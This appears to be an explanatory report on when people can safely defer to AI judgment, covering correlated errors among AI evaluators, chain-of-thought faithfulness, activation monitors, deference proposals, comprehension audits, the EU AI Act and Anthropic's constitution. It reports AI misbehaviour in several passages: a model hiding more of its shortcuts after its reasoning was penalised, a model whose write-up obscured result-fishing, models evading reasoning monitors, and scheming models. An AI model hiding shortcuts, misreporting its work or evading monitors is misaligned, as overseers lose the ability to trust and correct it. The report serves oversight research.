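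Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. The formula removes that agreement, so a pair whose mistakes are unrelated scores 0 and an identical, fully confident pair scores 1. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were also more similar to models of about the same ability from other developers. Faulty answer keys might explain some of this, since good models tend to give the same correct answer when the official answer is wrong. But they probably don't explain the similarity of the Google and Writer models, which were both wrong on about 22% of the questions.

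Shared errors also distort the scores that AI evaluators give other models. An evaluator will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of better ones. If the hospital used an older, trusted model to test a newer and better one, the hospital might therefore conclude that the new model didn't deserve more deference than the old one.

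In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine AI judges marked other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own (an average correlation of 0.84), and a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

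These models are old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reported an error correlation of 0.56 in 2026, which suggests that the problem remains. The table shows what that correlation would mean for 10,000 changes if the hospital added a second evaluator that was also right 95% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,291 |
| Only one right | 950 | 418 |
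| Both wrong | 25 | 291 |
| Chance that a shared verdict is wrong | 0.3% | 3.0% |

If the second evaluator agreed, the chance of error would fall from 5% to 3%, when the engineer might have expected 0.3%. Adding more models wouldn't help much. If every pair had that correlation, averaging the judgments of five models would reduce error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judgments, and however many models were added, the reduction would stay below that from 1.8 independent judgments.

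Disagreement between two such evaluators still gives the engineer an excellent reason to investigate, because each then has a 50% chance of being wrong. The second model would expose 209 of the first one's 500 errors this way, compared with 475 if their errors were independent. A second model is therefore more useful for finding changes to check than for approving changes without a check.

The hospital can measure the overlap in errors by running both evaluators on old changes and counting the ones that both misjudge. It might find that a less accurate model with different weaknesses is the better second evaluator. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels learned more on tasks where the two models were less alike.

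### When written reasons are evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A faithful chain of thought would show an engineer whether the evaluator had considered the order of deletion.

Training can make this reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

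Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 1,260 at the end, and the number its reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. This was one small run that didn't feed into any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

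When the evaluator's reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one anyway depends on how often it leaves shortcuts out of its reasoning. Suppose it takes a shortcut in 10% of its reviews, perhaps by skipping a long file, and never reports one it didn't take. If its reasoning leaves out 11.2% of its shortcuts, a review that mentions none has a 1.2% chance of involving one. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. Both are well below 10%, so the reasoning is useful evidence even when it isn't fully faithful. But the engineer can't calculate either chance without an independent count of shortcuts, and Google had one only because its researchers also examined the solutions.

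A model's confession is much stronger evidence than its silence. Fable 5 had little reason to write that it was fishing for better results unless it was, and its transcript showed the fishing that its write-up obscured. Developers who punish confessions risk losing this evidence. Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning is also more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it, because the model then has less room to hide its steps. OpenAI found that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to. OpenAI suggests this risk may be largely limited to tasks that take less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

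That protection may be weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, an engineer should infer less from the absence of a worrying thought in the written reasoning.

The hospital can test for unfaithful reasons without seeing inside the evaluator. It could submit 200 old changes twice, adding a note the second time that the head of IT wants the change approved today. Suppose 30 verdicts switch from "faulty" to "safe", far more than when the hospital repeats the changes without the note, and the evaluator mentions the note in its reasons for only five of those 30. The engineer would then know that the stated reasons can leave out something that decided the verdict. They could still use any claim they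 can check themselves, as they could with a dishonest debater's claims.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely. Lindsey says it now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic now monitors models in use with the help of tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

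A monitor can be useful long before it meets that standard. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the evaluator's verdicts is dishonest, and a monitor flags 80% of the dishonest verdicts and 1% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 verdicts, it would flag 8 of the 10 dishonest ones and about 100 honest ones. A flagged verdict would have only about a 7% chance of being dishonest, but that is ample reason to do a test restore of a backup before going ahead, and the engineer would need to do only about 108 of them. The monitor would still miss two dishonest verdicts, so it couldn't replace a test restore before changes that delete data.

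The 80% figure would be the hardest part to establish. By the rule of three, developers would need to test a monitor on about 300 dishonest verdicts, and it would have to catch every one, to show that it misses fewer than 1%. Developers have few confirmed cases of models deceiving people on their own initiative, so they may have to use models instructed or trained to lie, and the internal activity of those models could look different.

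A developer could also make a good monitor unreliable by training a model until the monitor stops flagging it. The model might become honest, or it might only learn to avoid activations that trigger the monitor, as Google's model learned to mention fewer of its shortcuts. Before relying on such a monitor, the hospital should ask whether the developer used the monitor's flags to train the model.

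## Published plans and rules for handing judgment over

The hospital can keep its engineer in charge until it has better evidence about the evaluator. AI developers have less time, because their models already produce research faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. Some researchers have therefore proposed conditions that a model should meet before people let its judgment replace their own. Lawmakers and developers have also written rules about how much control people must keep.

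*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they give AI systems the ability to cause them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand off decisions when the systems make the choices in practice, even if a person still signs them. For example, a child king may have the final word on going to war, but if he approves whatever his vizier suggests, the vizier is effectively deciding. A hospital could hand off trust alone by giving an AI agent the power to delete any file while engineers still chose what to delete. The AI Futures Project expects powerful organisations to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

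### Conditions for full deference

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes a spectrum of deference. At one end, developers treat every model as a possible saboteur. At the other, full deference, they rely on models for everything, including designing later models, and couldn't stop them if they turned out to be hostile. Partial deference lies in between. For example, a developer could trust models to do safety research but leave strategic decisions to people until later models were good enough to make those too.

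Full deference requires models that aren't scheming. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, along with anything else that would make tests misleading, such as models that act differently because they recognise a test, or tampering with the training data. This is a very large assumption, given the limits of test records. His other conditions are what a developer would still need to meet after solving this large part of the problem.

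The models must honestly try to do well on tasks that nobody can check, such as choosing a company's overall safety strategy. Their judgment should be comparable to that of top human experts, even on questions that offer little feedback. They must also let people correct them or shut them down through an official process. They must keep meeting these requirements while thousands of copies do the equivalent of years or decades of human work. As a rough standard, Greenblatt suggests that the situation should be as acceptable as if a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers were doing the work, but he admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

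Greenblatt hopes the first trusted models won't have to be perfect, because they would work on making their successors more trustworthy. He calls the starting points from which this would succeed the "Basin of Good Deference". A model that was slightly overconfident but cared about getting things right might notice the fault and train a better-calibrated successor. A scheming model would pass on its own aims instead. Greenblatt is fairly confident something like this basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to reach. The developer also can't easily check whether a model is in it, since improving a successor's judgment is one of the tasks that people can't grade.

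Greenblatt would defer to models only slightly more capable than the minimum the work requires. He expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and models at the level of top experts would already work much faster than people. Philosophers, by contrast, usually treat greater ability as a stronger reason to defer.

Suppose an honest error counts as one unit of harm and a lie as ten. An evaluator that lies in 1% of critical cases and makes honest errors in 10% of the rest does about 0.2 units of harm per case. A more capable evaluator that lies in 2% of critical cases and makes honest errors in only 5% of the rest does about 0.25 units, the same as the engineer would do alone.

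Greenblatt argues that a developer should defer to AI only when its best guess is that deferring is better than the alternatives. He warns that if time is running out, deferring could meet this test and still be extremely risky. Commenting on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he wrote that giving up control could plausibly be right even if there were a serious chance that the models were scheming. Its author replied that people shouldn't treat trusting untrustworthy AI as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

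Comparing risks is the right way to choose between bad options, but the result depends on which options the developer includes. If deferring carries a 15% risk of disaster and losing a race to a careless rival carries 20%, deferring looks better. It may look much worse if the developer also considers an agreement with the rival to slow down. Greenblatt would much prefer to buy more time.

### Models that start out like trusted people

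Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, also compares models with the people they would replace, arguing that developers should defer to models that reach better conclusions than people otherwise would. As a baseline, a developer could train models to imitate how the most reasonable people from every ideological background do research. If the models imitated these people faithfully, relying on the models would be at least as good as relying on the people.

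People can grade short tasks, but it is hard to get from those to work that would take them decades. Clymer's answer is to lengthen the tasks gradually. Each new task differs only a little from the last, so a model that has behaved well has little reason to change its behavior unless it was pretending. For example, copies of a model that works like a trusted researcher for three months could build and test one that does so for six months, and so on. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. Clymer means this as an illustration, not as the method developers will use.

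Small errors could still add up. If each doubling had a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that no later model corrected, the chance of completing all seven without one would be about 70%. Clymer hopes that a varied group of models would go wrong at different times and could correct one another. Kim and colleagues found that different models often give the same wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt this. A commenter on Clymer's essay adds that people know from long experience how other people's goals change, as when a lawyer decides to become a monk, but have no such experience with AI.

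### Work that only looks sound

Clymer wrote the essay to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, who criticise plans to automate safety research. He summarises their objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out". They argue that developers want AI to solve problems they can't solve themselves, so they may not recognise a good solution. On this view, if developers train a model on their own opinions of its answers, it will learn to repeat their mistakes persuasively.

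Clymer instead proposes grading how models reach their conclusions. Graders would ask whether a model responds sensibly to new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. Developers would then withhold all research after 2020 from a model's training and test whether it could rediscover the main results.

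Another commenter thinks Clymer misunderstands what critics mean by "slop". According to the commenter, critics mean work with subtle faults that is hard to tell from good work, not work that is obviously bad. The commenter finds that correcting a language model's mathematics can take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer replies that models trained to look for subtle faults would be as good as people at finding them.

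That reply is weak if people also grade the search for faults, because a model could learn to look careful, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to win approval. The test on withheld research is a better answer because persuasion can't change what researchers later discovered. But it covers only discoveries that people eventually recognised, and a model that does well on those could still produce slop where nobody can tell it from good work.

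*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) notes that someone can judge a physics textbook by reading it, or by checking its authors' reputations and the review process. Most judgments use both kinds of evidence. A detective may believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence, because a superintelligence could have invented it. As models improve, overseers therefore need to know more about how a model produced an argument, even if the argument looks as good as before.

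Research that aims to raise a score is easy to judge. Most science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematical proofs help settle disagreements. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that nobody can test by experiment or proof before they have to judge it. Examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and some parts of AI safety, such as working out how a future system might cause harm. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, despite its new concepts, because physicists could test its predictions. People can only think and argue about conceptual questions, and they have often disagreed about them for centuries.

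The decision to defer depends partly on conceptual research. Someone has to judge from many test results whether a model is safe to trust, and no experiment can confirm that judgment in advance. Asking the model whether to trust it would be circular. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this judgment won't require major conceptual advances, but he doesn't rule out that it will.

One published plan is to automate testable research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from a model, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed the mistakes could find them with AI help. Another method is to train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can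 still grade. The results would be evidence of how it will do on problems people can't grade. None of these methods works well if a scheming model behaves properly only on problems that people can grade.

Carlsmith also separates automating research from handing it off. A model could do safety research as well as the best experts while people continued to evaluate its work. They could let the research run and intervene only when they saw a problem. This keeps much of the speed of automation without full deference, but only while people understand the research well enough to see the problems.

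### Auditing what people understand

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a way to measure that understanding. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a developer trains its models. The experts study it without telling the researchers responsible, then call those researchers to a meeting at short notice and question them for perhaps ninety minutes, as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They have to show that they understood the work when they approved it, so reading up on it afterwards doesn't count.

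Together, the researchers must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They need only be familiar with the findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain the deeper causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the field understands well. Only one of them needs to be able to answer each important question.

If the team fails, the developer would have to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw the affected ones. Individuals would not be punished, partly to reduce the temptation to cheat.

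If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits would have about a 58% chance, and the developer would need 90 to reach 99%. Seventeen passes in a row would therefore be weak reassurance, because they would rule out only failure rates above about 16% with 95% confidence.

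Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. This suggests that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, over nearly three times as much code. Comments are only an indirect sign of attention, and the companies with the most advanced models may work differently.

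The audits may be strictest about the wrong things. They require deep understanding of the engineering but only familiarity with the results, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering well but drew poor conclusions from their experiments. A team can also fully understand an experiment and still misinterpret its results.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI developer yet. Auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access, and competition may tempt companies to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a legal requirement for audits by outsiders whom the developer doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

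This proposal comes closest of those here to forbidding preemptive deference. A team couldn't approve research just because a model judged it sound, although a researcher who understood an experiment could still prefer the model's interpretation to their own. The rule would also block excellent research that no person could follow. Clymer would accept such research once the models had proved better and more trustworthy than people, whereas Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until someone had made a strong case that the system was safe without it.

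### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients doctors see first. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and stop it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular case.

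These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted a package of changes in June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new regulation kept the oversight duties unchanged but delayed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use. High-risk systems that are parts of regulated products have until August 2028. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mostly provide extra time.

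Most of Article 14 doesn't forbid preemptive deference, since it requires that people be able to stop deferring but not that they ever do so. A doctor could adopt a system's ranking of emergency patients every time, as long as the doctor knew about automation bias and could have overridden the ranking.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law does forbid preemptive deference here, except in police, border and asylum work where the requirement is considered disproportionate under other laws. This check is still weaker than Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker procedure, because the two people can know the system's answer before they examine the match.

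Awareness and the power to override may not achieve much by themselves. Warnings didn't stop Jain and colleagues' raters from following the AI's mistakes, and most of the bail judges made poor use of their power to override. Overseers also have to know when to override. Article 14 requires that systems allow overseers to understand them, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

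The hospital's evaluator probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, since it reviews backup software and makes no decisions about patients. If so, Article 14 wouldn't stop the hospital from putting changes live without human review whenever the evaluator rates them as safe. Article 14 would probably apply to a model that ranked emergency patients for treatment.

### Autonomy that grows with trust

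In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants from its model Claude. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to oversee, correct or shut down AI systems during the current period of development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't deceive people or sabotage their work to get its way.

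Anthropic wants Claude to accept human control because training is imperfect and people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgment are good enough to justify more independence. A model with subtly bad values might sincerely judge them to be good, so its confidence isn't enough to show that they are. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes have to accept human control when acting independently would have been better, and that the resulting loss may not be small.

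Claude's constitution says Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and expects to widen the range of actions that AI systems may take on their own as people gain confidence in their values and behaviour. It treats giving AI systems irrevocable power over high-stakes matters as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. This resembles Greenblatt's partial deference, but the constitution doesn't set a measurable threshold for each increase in autonomy. Anthropic decides when Claude has earned more autonomy, and it also makes money when customers give Claude more to do.

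The constitution restricts when Claude may put its own judgment above people's control, but not when people may defer to Claude. An engineer could accept every verdict from Claude without breaking the constitution's rules, and a company could let Claude run most of its research as long as people could still take the work back. Like most of Article 14, the constitution protects people's ability to withdraw deference but doesn't forbid preemptive deference.

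People can take back control more reliably in some arrangements than in others. The hospital's engineer can disconnect the evaluator whatever its aims are. Under full deference as Greenblatt describes it, people would have no independent way to stop the models and could take back control only if the models still accepted correction.
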